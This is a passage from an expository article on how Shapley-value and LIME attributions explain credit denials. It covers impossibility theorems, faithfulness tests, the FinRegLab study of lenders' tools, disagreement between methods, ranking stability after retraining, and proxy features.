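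Shanklin and colleagues see good reasons both for and against dividing a joint effect among factors. Dividing it avoids counting the full effect toward several factors, but it can lower a factor's rank even when correcting that factor alone would remove the whole effect. They don't think single replacements should determine the principal reasons either, because of the overdetermined cases.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) tested how often an equal split of joint effects changes the order of features, using German credit data. It took 138 applicants whose predicted chance of being creditworthy was below 30 percent and found changes, involving 2.5 features on average, that raised it to at least 80 percent. It then divided the improvement among the changed features, first with an equal split and then with its own method, which accounts for how the score varies between the original and changed records.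 The two methods gave the same order for 87.7 percent of applicants, so the choice of method mattered for about one in eight. The test covered only features that were already part of a successful change.

A lender can get both shares and but-for tests from the same calculation. To compute exact Shapley values for four factors against one reference, the lender must score all 16 combinations of the applicant's and the reference's values. Those scores include the results of correcting each factor alone and each combination of factors together. Averaging them into four numbers loses the information about which corrections would cross the cutoff, unless the lender checks the individual scores first.

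## Theorems on what an attribution can reveal about a model

Suppose Ines had only her Shapley values, not the model runs behind them, and wanted to know whether slightly higher utilization would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that for many classes of model, nobody could answer this reliably from the Shapley values alone.

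### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average reference score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that this requirement needs a reference. If the shares had to add up to the score itself, then for a model that gives everyone a score of 2, the method would have to divide the 2 among features that have no effect on the score.

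An additive model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. An attribution method is linear, in the sense used here, if it gives each feature in an additive model the attribution it would get if that feature's function were the whole model.

The baseline and interventional versions of SHAP have both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up each feature's effect on the score along a straight line from the reference to the applicant. The theorem does not cover LIME, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version of SHAP to later work.

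The class of possible models must also be "moderately rich", meaning that for any way the score might vary with a feature near the applicant's value, the class includes models that vary that way there and continue in straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size qualify, but linear models do not. Finally, some of the reference values must lie outside the region near the applicant's value.

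### Same share, opposite behavior

Suppose an applicant has 60 percent utilization and the reference has 30 percent. The table gives utilization's contribution to the score in three models, each linear between the values shown.

| Utilization | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (reference) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 55% | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 60% (applicant) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 65% | 1.05 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
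| **Share of utilization** | **0.9** | **0.9** | **−0.9** |

Completeness fixes the share here at the applicant's value minus the reference's. Utilization therefore gets the same share in models A and B, although slightly higher utilization would raise the score in A and lower it in B. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant, yet utilization's shares in them have opposite signs.

The general proof uses the same construction. For any behavior near the applicant and any desired share, Bilodeau and colleagues adjust the slope of the line that leads out of the neighborhood until the reference score produces that share. Linearity lets them do this for each feature separately and add up the curves. Shrinking the neighborhood doesn't help, because the share still depends on the score at a distant reference.

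They state the consequence as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the score rises with utilization near the applicant's value, and the alternative is that it falls. The test's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the null hypothesis is true, that the user keeps it. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the alternative is true, that the user rejects the null hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both. According to the theorem, no test based on the shares can do better than

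specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

To see why, let h be the probability that a user who sees a share of 0.9 rejects the null hypothesis. If the model is A, the user is right with probability 1 − h, so the specificity is at most 1 − h. If the model is B, the user is right with probability h, so the sensitivity is at most h. The specificity and sensitivity therefore add up to at most 1.

Both measures describe worst-case performance. A test that was right for every model except B would still fail by this standard, so the theorem does not show that people who read SHAP values are right only half the time.

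Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for some very simple models, such as ax² − x with a drawn from a standard bell curve. For an applicant with x = 1 and a reference group in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6, the share is 0.4a − 1 and the slope at the applicant's value is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time. That figure depends on the chosen distribution, and credit models aren't drawn from a bell curve. But SHAP was also usually close to random guessing in experiments that included a credit-approval dataset.

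### Running the model instead

Once someone has stated the question precisely, repeated runs of the model can answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues work this out for the question of whether the output changes at all when a feature moves by up to δ, or changes somewhere by at least ε. They assume that the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. A change of ε at one point then implies some change over a stretch about 2ε/L wide, and each run at a random value in the range has a chance of 2ε/(Lδ) of landing there. The chance that n runs detect the change is

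1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the method never reports a change that isn't there.

For example, if L is 1 and a lender is looking for a change of one percentage point in the output when the feature moves by up to five points, each random run has a 40 percent chance of detecting the change. Five runs then detect it more than 90 percent of the time. The formula assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the output peaks at the end of the range, half the stretch is missing, and it takes 11 random runs to pass 90 percent. Five evenly spaced values that include the end of the range would always detect the change.

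Joint changes are much harder to search. For ten features at once, each random run succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues say the search needs roughly 20,000 runs. A peak in a corner of the range would raise that number to more than 20 million. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing the runs can do much better in the worst case.

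Boosted trees break the assumption about L because their scores jump at each split. However, the lender knows where the splits are. If only utilization varies, the score can change only at the trees' utilization thresholds, so running the model once in each interval they define gives the score at every utilization value.

### A large share for an irrelevant feature

Starting with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have constructed models for which Shapley values give a larger share to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction than to a relevant one.

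Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define irrelevance through sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A feature is irrelevant to the applicant's prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, though it may still matter to the predictions for other people.

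A two-feature example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, can be retold as a credit model with these scores:

| | Late payment | No late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1 | 1 |
| Long history | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The applicant has a short history and a late payment. The short history alone guarantees a score of 1, so the late payment doesn't affect the score. Suppose the reference group is spread evenly over the four combinations of these features, with an average score of 0.75. If the late payment enters first, it raises the average to 1.25, and if it enters second, it changes nothing. Its share is the average of these two effects, 0.25. The short history adds 0.25 when it enters first and subtracts 0.25 when it enters second, so its share is 0. The late payment also ranks first when the applicant is compared with a single person who has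 a long history and no late payment, with a share of 1.0 against 0.5 for the short history.

The example is less damaging for a denial notice. Suppose the lender denies anyone who scores above 0. It then approves only people with a long history and no late payment, so a late payment is enough for a denial. The late payment is therefore relevant to the denial, even though it is irrelevant to the score being exactly 1. The same holds for any cutoff at which the lender denies this applicant and approves anyone.

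Marques-Silva and Huang also give examples with yes-or-no outputs. In one, the output is 1 only if the first of four features is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. For a record with none of the four, the irrelevant first feature gets a share of 0.172 and the three relevant ones get −0.120 each. No lender would want this as a lending rule, because it would deny people with exactly one of three problems and approve people with two.

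To measure how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one record in 61.7 percent of the functions, but in only 10 percent of all combinations of function and record. An irrelevant feature ranked first in 0.16 percent of the combinations. These rates are weak evidence about lending. If a credit model's features are problems on a person's record, adding a problem should never lower the predicted risk, and only 166 of the functions behave this way.

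*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't change abruptly.

### Replies and repairs

One could reply that attribution and relevance measure different things and needn't agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that an irrelevant feature should still have no importance, because no minimal set of changes that alters the prediction includes it. This is convincing if people read the ranking as a list of things that could have changed the outcome. But a Shapley share is only a feature's average effect over all orders of adding the features, and the 0.25 for the late payment is correct in that sense.

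Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function that people use with Shapley's formula, not to the formula itself. Their replacement value function sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The short history then gets a share of 1 and the late payment gets 0. They prove that with this value function a feature's share is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

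The repaired shares can take much longer to compute than ordinary SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues show that computing them is NP-hard for some types of model whose SHAP values are quick to calculate, so no known method is fast in every case. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that finding out whether a feature is relevant is already NP-hard for very simple classifiers, so any measure that gives zero to irrelevant features is also hard to compute.

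A less demanding change is to apply SHAP to whether the output matches the applicant's, instead of to the output's numerical value. With two classes, this amounts to attributing the decision. On six small decision trees with 112 records in total, the ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 records, and the modified version did so for none. However, the change comes with no guarantee. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) surveys newer algorithms for computing the repaired shares.

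### What a share reveals about a credit model

Many credit models are simpler than the theorems assume. For example, a lender rules out models B and C by constraining its model so that higher utilization never lowers the score. But the direction of the effect then follows from the constraint, and the share gives no further information about it. The table shows what someone can infer from a share measured against a single known reference.

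| What the person knows about the model | What the share reveals |
|---|---|
| It is linear | The effect of any change in the feature, unless the applicant and the reference have the same value |
| It is a scorecard with known ranges | The difference in points between the applicant's range and the reference's, but nothing about other ranges |
| It is additive and monotone (each feature pushes the score in one direction only) | The exact effect of switching to the reference's value; a smaller change in that direction has between none and all of this effect |
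| It is additive, with curves of any shape | The exact effect of switching to the reference's value, but nothing about other values |

Additivity alone therefore doesn't get around the theorem, because the theorem's counterexamples are themselves sums of one-feature curves. It does make the share a correct answer to the different question of what would happen if the applicant had the reference's value for that feature. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that with a reference group, the share is the feature's contribution minus its average contribution in the group.

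Joint effects between pairs of features weaken this result only by a known amount. They are the only kind possible in a boosted model whose trees are at most two splits deep. Shapley values split each joint effect evenly between its two features, so replacing a feature's value with that of a single reference lowers the score by the feature's share plus half of its joint effects. If no joint effect is negative, the top feature is certain to be the best single feature to replace when its share exceeds every other feature's by at least half of that other feature's joint effects. Ines's utilization led her missed payment by 0.4, but half of their joint effect was 0.8, so utilization was not certain to be the best one to replace. Bordt and von Luxburg show that Shapley methods that report pairs separately can fully recover a model whose joint effects are all between pairs.

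Monotone models also make the repaired shares easier to compute. To test whether some features are sufficient for a denial, the lender can give all the others their most favorable values and run the model once. If the model still denies the applicant, no other values of the changed features would have led to approval. The repaired shares are then the baseline Shapley values of the decision, with an ideal applicant as the reference. Computing them for five features takes 32 runs, although some of the combinations of actual and ideal values may be impossible. Attributing the score instead of the decision can still rank an irrelevant feature first, even when the model is monotone, as in the three-feature example of Fernández-Loría and colleagues.

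For larger tree models, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether someone who already knows an applicant's score can learn anything from the explanation about the model's outputs for other people. With interventional SHAP, they can't if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, even if the model is additive and they see the explanations for many applicants. A known limit on depth makes the explanations informative, but in practice that limit may be too loose to help. A boosted model with 300 trees of depth five is equivalent to a single tree of depth 1,500 at most, and the proof for that depth requires a sample of more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ records.

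Günther and colleagues recommend giving people information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. Without that information, an applicant can't tell which row of the table applies.

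## Tests of whether the top feature is faithful and stable

A lender can test its top-ranked feature by altering records and running the model again. Some tests measure whether the explanation is faithful, and others measure whether it is stable, meaning that it stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as retraining the model with a new random seed. An explanation can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a program that named late payments as the main reason for every denial would often be wrong, even though its explanation never changed.

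### Removing features, keeping them and predicting the change

Two common tests come from research on text models, in which the tester deletes words and records how the output changes. A lender would replace values with the reference's instead of deleting them. Let s(x) be the applicant's score and R the set of features that the explanation names. Adapted from the definitions that Shanklin and colleagues give, the tests are

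comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R replaced)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with everything except R replaced)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score falls a lot when the named features are removed. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the score stays nearly as high when only those features are kept.

The two can conflict even over a single feature. Ines's score was 0 and the reference score was −3.0. Her utilization added 1.2, and the combination of her missed payment and young file added 1.6.

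| Feature named | Score with it replaced | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | −1.2 | 1.2 | −1.8 | **1.8** |
| Missed payments | −1.6 | **1.6** | −3.0 | 3.0 |

Missed payments rank first on comprehensiveness because replacing them removes the whole joint effect. But utilization ranks first on sufficiency because it raises the score by itself, while a missed payment on an old file adds nothing.

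A third test, infidelity, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The tester makes many changes to the record, and the attributions serve as predictions of how much each change will lower the score:

infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here φᵢ is the attribution to feature i and I is the change. If each feature is coded 1 for the applicant's value and 0 for the reference's, Iᵢ is 1 for each feature the tester replaces and 0 for the rest. The first term is then the sum of the replaced features' attributions, and the second is the actual fall in the score. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

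Infidelity depends on which features the tester replaces together. Ines's Shapley values were 1.2 for utilization, 0.8 each for missed payments and account age, and 0.2 for the loan amount. If the tester replaces one feature at a time, the values for missed payments and account age are each off by 0.8, so the infidelity is (0.64 + 0.64)/4 = 0.32. A list of the actual single-feature reductions, 1.2, 1.6, 1.6 and 0.2, has an infidelity of 0 on this test. If the tester replaces all four features together, the Shapley values sum to the actual fall of 3.0, so their infidelity is 0. The single-feature reductions sum to 4.6, so their infidelity is (4.6 − 3.0)² = 2.56.

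Perturbation tests replace features with random values instead of fixed ones. The tester changes the top-ranked features many times, leaves the others alone, and averages the size of the change in the output, |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is the altered record. A large average is good. A companion test changes only the lower-ranked features, where a small average is good. Because both tests ignore the direction of the change, a feature that strongly lowered the applicant's risk can score well even though it could not be a reason for a denial.

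All of these tests score altered records, so the difficulties with references and impossible records affect the tests as much as the attributions.

### Three tests with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other about the same explanations of the same output. Their example is abstract, but it can be retold as a credit model. An applicant has late payments, high utilization, recent inquiries and a short history, and the score is 20. With any one of the four alone, or none, the score is 0. Correcting late payments lowers the score by 12, correcting utilization by 3, inquiries by 2 and history by 1. Three competing explanations give the features these attributions:

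| | Late payments | Utilization | Inquiries | Short history | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **12** | 3 | 2 | 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 | **4** | 3 | 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2 | 1 | **4** | 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The infidelity column uses one replacement at a time, and the last two columns treat the two highest-ranked features as the ones the explanation names. A scores better than B on infidelity but worse on sufficiency. B scores better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The best-scoring explanation differs from test to test, and so does its top feature.

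The conflict arises because correcting either inquiries or short history alone barely changes the score, but correcting both lowers it from 20 to 1. Comprehensiveness captures this drop because the tester removes both features together, while infidelity measured one feature at a time misses it. Adding a problem never lowers the score in this model, so the conflict doesn't depend on a perverse rule that no lender would use.

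Whether the choice of test matters depends on interactions between features. In an additive model, replacing a set of features lowers the score by the sum of their shares, and keeping only that set lowers it by the sum of the other shares. The features with the largest shares therefore do best on both tests, and the shares also have an infidelity of zero. A lender with an ordinary scorecard, which is additive, can use whichever test is convenient.

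According to Shanklin and colleagues, the tests disagree because each one checks a different interpretation of the explanation. Infidelity tests whether the explanation's numbers predict changes in the score. Comprehensiveness tests whether the score depends on the named features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to support it. The researchers examined eight published tests and found that they differed in how the explanation was interpreted, which altered records the tester used, and how the tester combined the results. Better measurement can't settle these differences, so someone has to decide what the explanation is for and choose a test to match.

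That also limits what a good result proves. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure of Nair and colleagues, which names the factors with the largest Shapley shares, always gets the highest possible mark on one test. In that test, the lender replaces groups of factors, drawn with the weights Kernel SHAP uses, and calculates the correlation between the fall in the score and the fraction of the notice's factors that the group contains. A lender could truthfully report that no other notice of the same length did better. But the test is the Shapley ranking in another form, so a critic who thinks joint effects should not be split would learn nothing from the result.

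### The FinRegLab study of lenders' tools

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab to test explanation tools on real credit records (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools in consumer lending.

The data came from a national credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card within 24 months. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network, which the study calls complex, used 652.

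Five companies supplied tools for explaining denials, and the researchers added four open-source versions. Each tool selected four features for each of 3,000 people whose default probability the boosted-tree model put above 10 percent. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools selected the features with the largest positive values, which raised the predicted risk most. The other two ranked features by absolute value, so they could select one that had lowered the applicant's predicted risk.

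In the first test of faithfulness, the researchers matched each denied applicant with the person most similar on the four named features and checked whether the model would have approved that person. If the four features explain the denial, such approvals should be rare. In the second test, they changed the named features in the applicant's favor where possible and measured how far the default probability fell. They ran both tests on randomly chosen features for comparison.

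| Model | How the features were chosen | Similar applicants approved | Change in default probability | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | Largest positive SHAP values | **4%** | **−4 points** | **13%** |
| Complex models | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models | At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Largest positive SHAP values | **9%** | −7 points | 9% |
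| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | **−12 points** | **16%** |
| Logistic regression | At random | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

For the complex models, the SHAP tools that used positive values were clearly better than chance on both tests, while LIME was hardly better than chance on either. The four features that these SHAP tools named also lowered the predicted risk more than the features most closely correlated with them. This is a harder test than a comparison with random features, because a tool could easily name the wrong one of two features that measure nearly the same thing.

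LIME's poor result may be partly due to ranking features by absolute value, which two of its three versions did, rather than to LIME itself. The two SHAP tools that ranked features this way also performed badly on the complex models. Judging by the study's averages, the model would have approved roughly 20 percent of the similar applicants those two tools picked out, compared with 4 percent for the SHAP tools that used positive values. A lender could make the mistake of ranking by absolute value with any attribution method, but can easily avoid it.

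For logistic regression, SHAP did better than LIME when the researchers compared similar applicants, but LIME did better when they changed the features. Applicants with similar utilization tend to have similar late payments too, so a feature can do well on the first test partly because of other features correlated with it. Even a copy of utilization that the model never uses would pass the first test, but it would fail the second because changing an unused feature has no effect on the score.

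Both tests measure the four features together, so they reveal little about whether the first one should be ranked first. The researchers checked the order only by comparing the effect of changing the first two features with that of changing the last two. On the complex models, the first two had the larger effect on average for every SHAP tool. But some companies also submitted their own models with explanations, and for three of the five in this test, the first two features had the larger effect only about half the time, no better than a random order.

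The study is also old. The applicants are from 2011 and 2012, the tools were on the market in the early 2020s, and vendors have had years to change them. The credit bureau hid the names of some features, so the companies couldn't turn their results into the broader reasons that appear on notices. Blattner and Spiess had no correct answers to compare the results with, so they could rank the tools against each other and against chance but couldn't say how often a tool was right.

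Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation comes closer to measuring that because they knew the true formula for default. Their top factors usually matched it. But they tested only simulated records, six factors and a good model, so the older study is still the better guide to how commercial tools handle hundreds of overlapping features.

Zest AI, one of the vendors in the FinRegLab study, draws a stronger conclusion from it. Its white paper *Model Explainability* (2025), which promotes the company's products, calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain machine-learning decisions and states that no other approach performed better in the study. The claim about performance is true of the comparison with similar applicants. But when the researchers changed the features on the logistic regression, a LIME tool did best, reversing 32 percent of denials, compared with 27 percent for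 the best SHAP tool. The study masks the companies' identities, so readers can't look up how Zest AI's tool did.

Zest AI then ran its own experiment, which extended the FinRegLab method. It grouped features into reasons, as lenders do for notices, and replaced all the features behind a stated reason with values from approved borrowers. Grouping addresses a gap in the earlier study. Zest AI reports that the experiment validated its explanations, but the company chose the test and ran it on its own product.

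### When SHAP and LIME disagree

Researchers often call conflicts between attribution methods the disagreement problem, after the title of a paper by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (circulated in 2022, published in a journal in 2024). In a recent example from lending, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), Pratama and Tseng trained a combination of five models on 32,581 public loan applications. They explained its predictions with SHAP for 100 applicants and LIME for 50, then averaged the size of each feature's attribution to get one overall ranking per method.

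LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features. However, LIME's first feature, owning a home outright, was only eleventh under SHAP. SHAP's first feature, the size of the loan relative to income, was third under LIME and was the only feature in both top threes. The reported rank correlation of 0.43 for the eight shared features means that the two methods ordered 20 of the 28 possible pairs the same way and eight the opposite way.

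Even the overlap of eight features out of ten is only about two more than chance would produce, since two lists of ten drawn at random from the model's 17 input columns would share about six.

LIME and SHAP may disagree about home ownership without either being wrong. Suppose owning a home lowers the score by 1 and one applicant in ten is an owner. The LIME coefficient could be about 1 in size for every applicant, because it measures the effect of switching the feature on or off. The Shapley value, which is measured against the average applicant, would be −0.9 for owners and 0.1 for everyone else, so its average absolute value across applicants would be only 0.18. A feature that has a large effect on a small group can therefore rank high under LIME and low under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng don't test this explanation, and sampling could also account for some of the difference.

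They warn against averaging the two rankings in the hope of a consensus, which their own system did. If two methods agree on which features matter but not on their order, the averaged order depends on how the analyst rescaled the numbers.

These overall rankings don't show how often the methods agree about an individual applicant. If SHAP ranked utilization first for half of a lender's applicants and late payments first for the other half, and LIME did the reverse, their overall averages could be identical even though they disagreed about the top feature for every applicant.

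In the FinRegLab study, Blattner and Spiess counted how many of the four named features any two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. They report averages for all pairs of tools, for pairs of SHAP tools and for pairs of LIME tools, which are enough to calculate the average for a SHAP tool paired with a LIME tool.

| Pair of tools | Logistic regression (44 features) | Complex models (652 features) |
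|---|---|---|
| Two SHAP tools that use positive values | 2.4 of 4 | 1.8 of 4 |
| Two LIME tools | 1.1 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 |
| One SHAP tool and one LIME tool | 1.3 of 4 | 0.35 of 4 |
| Two random choices | 0.4 of 4 | 0.02 of 4 |

On the complex models, a SHAP tool and a LIME tool would usually have given an applicant lists with no features in common. Two of the better SHAP tools agreed on fewer than half of the features, even though they applied versions of the same method to the same model.

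Blattner and Spiess attribute much of the disagreement among tools to near-duplicates among the 652 features. For example, one tool might name the average change in all card balances and another the change in store-card balances. They conclude that grouping features into broader categories removes most of the disagreement among the best tools, but their figures support this only for very broad categories. Sorting the features into 14 kinds of information, such as utilization or severe delinquency, raised the average overlap between the best SHAP tools from 1.8 to 2.25 of four, so about four fifths of the disagreement remained. The overlap reached 3.1 only when they sorted the features by loan type into mortgages, home-equity lines, credit cards and everything else. With just four categories, much of that agreement is inevitable, and a category as broad as "credit cards" does little to explain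 a denial.

They also measured the correlation between the features that two tools ranked in the same position. For the best SHAP tools on the logistic regression, the average correlation was 0.67, so many of the mismatches were between related measures.

### Which ranking is wrong?

Two rankings can differ and both be accurate if they measure different things. This can happen with a ranking by share and a ranking by single replacements, or with two SHAP rankings that use different references.

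Agreement between tools doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Blattner and Spiess point out that nobody should want a good tool to agree with one that picks features at random. Agreement between tools that share a method or a software library is more worrying in practice, because they can also share its faults. If two lenders run path-dependent TreeSHAP without knowing it, their explanations may match and still reflect how the training software happened to arrange the trees.

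When attribution methods disagree, their rankings alone can't show which method is right. To test methods against a known answer, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, created 24 datasets in which they knew how much each of two features mattered. They trained tree models on these data and compared six local attribution methods, including LIME and three versions of SHAP. The attributions differed in both size and sign. LIME and a similar method gave too much weight to irrelevant features, while the SHAP versions favored one feature over the other when both mattered equally.

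But like the Bank of England staff simulation, this test compared the explanations with the rule that had generated the data, which the trained models had not always learned. In one dataset, the outcome depended equally on both features. The random forest trained on it was right only 85 percent of the time, and its built-in measure of importance was 0.69 for the first feature and 0.31 for the second. An accurate explanation of that forest could well have favored the first feature too.

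For an individual denial, the lender can usually determine whether the ranking is right by restating it as a definite claim and running the model to test that claim, as in Ines's case. If nobody at the lender can say what the ranking means, no test can show whether it is right.

### Retraining the same model

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and an applicant might expect the same record to produce the same reason afterward. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested this with the mildest form of retraining, changing only the random seed. Using the 2005 records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, they trained 100 boosted-tree models with identical settings. The models performed almost equally well. Each had a 77.4 to 78.1 percent chance of giving a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

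For each model, they added up the absolute SHAP values of all customers and ranked the 79 features.

| Feature | Ranks across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | first in 96, second in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | first in 4, second in 93, third in 3 |
| Amount paid in September | between third and seventh |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
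| Payment eight months late in April | last in all 100 |

The strongest and weakest features kept their places, but those in the middle moved a great deal. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.98 even though one feature moved by 46 places. Overall agreement can therefore be high while the third or fourth reason on a notice changes from one model to the next.

The stability at the bottom of the ranking means little, because only two of the 30,000 customers were eight months late in April and the models had almost nothing to learn from that feature. The credit limit ranked first partly because of how Lin and Wang prepared the data. They kept the credit limit as a single feature but split the September payment status into 11 yes-or-no features, one of which ranked second by itself. If they had ranked the payment status as a single feature, it might have come first.

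As in Pratama and Tseng, these rankings cover the whole population, so the top feature may not be a reason for a particular person's denial. Even when credit limit ranks first overall, a customer's high limit may have a large SHAP value that lowers their predicted risk. In Pratama and Tseng's data, income raised the predicted risk for some applicants and lowered it for others, and the more common direction accounted for only 53 percent of cases.

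### Equally accurate models

Changing the seed leaves most of the training process the same, but lenders can also choose between types of model that predict about equally well and may rely on different features. In an extreme case from Ayad and colleagues' data, the second feature was an exact copy of the first, like the two identical utilization figures discussed earlier. A single decision tree and a random forest both predicted the outcome perfectly, but by their built-in importance measures, the tree used only the first feature, while the forest used both almost equally (0.49 and 0.51).

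In the FinRegLab study, the boosted-tree model and the larger neural network separated defaulters from other borrowers almost equally well. They scored 0.871 and 0.860 on the same measure on which Lin and Wang's models scored about 0.78. Yet for the same applicant, the features named by the SHAP tools that used positive values overlapped by an average of only 30 percent between the two models. That was the highest overlap for any pair of models, and some other pairs overlapped by less than 10 percent.

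Two other studies found much more agreement between models. Pratama and Tseng's five component models shared 86 percent of their top ten features on average, and all five had loan grade and loan size relative to income in the top three. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, refitting the model with other software rarely changed the top factor.

The number of features probably explains much of the difference. Of the two newer studies, one ranked 17 features and the other six factors, while the FinRegLab study had 652 features, many nearly interchangeable. Pratama and Tseng also compared overall rankings, in which individual differences average out, and Sudjianto and Burakov refitted the same kind of model. A lender can therefore expect its top reason to be fairly stable if it uses a few well-separated factors and keeps the same kind of model, but not if it ranks hundreds of raw features.

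Since many models and explanations may be equally defensible, whoever controls a model may be able to influence the explanations people receive.

### Sampling noise and real differences

When the top feature changes, the first step is to check whether the model has changed or only the estimate. Kernel SHAP and LIME base their estimates on random samples, so repeating the explanation shows how much the estimates vary.

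For example, an applicant's exact Shapley values might be 1.1 for late payments and 1.0 for utilization. If the estimated difference is normally distributed around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a single run wrongly ranks utilization first 31 percent of the time. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so with 16 times as many samples it falls to 0.05, and utilization ranks first only 2 percent of the time.

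Now suppose the lender retrains the model, and the exact values under the new model are 0.9 for late payments and 1.3 for utilization. Utilization ranks first, and more samples will only make that clearer. A lender can distinguish sampling noise from a real difference between models by explaining each model several times. If the runs for one model differ as much as the runs for different models, the change is probably noise. If each model's runs agree but the results still differ between models, the models treat the applicant differently. An exact method such as TreeSHAP with a fixed reference has no sampling noise, so any change in the ranking comes from the model.

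Noise in the estimate is an error in explaining the model that made the decision, and the lender can fix it with more computation. More computation won't remove a difference between models, because that difference isn't an error in either explanation.

Attributions can also be unstable because the model is sensitive to small changes in an applicant's record. Pratama and Tseng divided their 100 applicants into five groups with similar characteristics and found that attributions varied widely within each group. Groups of about 20 people are not very uniform, which may explain some of the variation, but changing the inputs by around 1 percent also moved the model's predicted probability of default by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Faithful explanations of such a model have to vary between similar people, and smoothing them would hide a fault that the lender ought to fix.

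Lin and Wang suggest that lenders be wary of giving a customer a highly ranked feature as a reason if its rank changes a lot between models. That is sensible advice for choosing a model, but once a model has denied someone, the reason has to match that model. The August use of revolving credit may have added most to a customer's score even though 99 other models would have put something else first. Leaving it out would then make the notice more stable but less accurate.

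## Whether the top feature causes missed payments

Lenders train credit models to predict default, using records of past borrowers. A feature that is only correlated with default can predict it as well as one that causes it. In *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?*, Mathis Jander gives the example of premium bank accounts. People with these accounts rarely default, so a model may give the account a lot of weight, but the account is probably just a sign of wealth. Such a feature is called a proxy because it stands in for something the model has no direct measure of.

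The true top feature of a credit score can be a proxy for what causes missed payments. Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers have unstable incomes, and whether a borrower defaults depends only on their income.

| Utilization | Income | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | unstable | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| High | stable | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| Low | unstable | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Low | stable | 640 | 32 | 5% |

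Credit records don't show how stable a person's income is. A model that uses only utilization would estimate a default rate of 17.5 percent for people with high utilization (56 of 320) and 6.5 percent for the rest (44 of 680). In this model, high utilization adds 1.12 to the log-odds of default. SHAP would correctly rank it first, but paying off everyone's cards would still leave 100 defaults, the same number as before.

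### A top feature unrelated to default

The top feature may not even be a proxy. Suppose feature A is an applicant's card balance, which rises with financial strain and also swings with the season as people spend more or less. Feature B is the seasonal swing alone, which the lender knows from the date of the application. Default depends only on strain. All three quantities are measured from their averages, so

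A = strain + swing, B = swing

The best linear model is A − B, which removes the season from the balance and leaves the strain.

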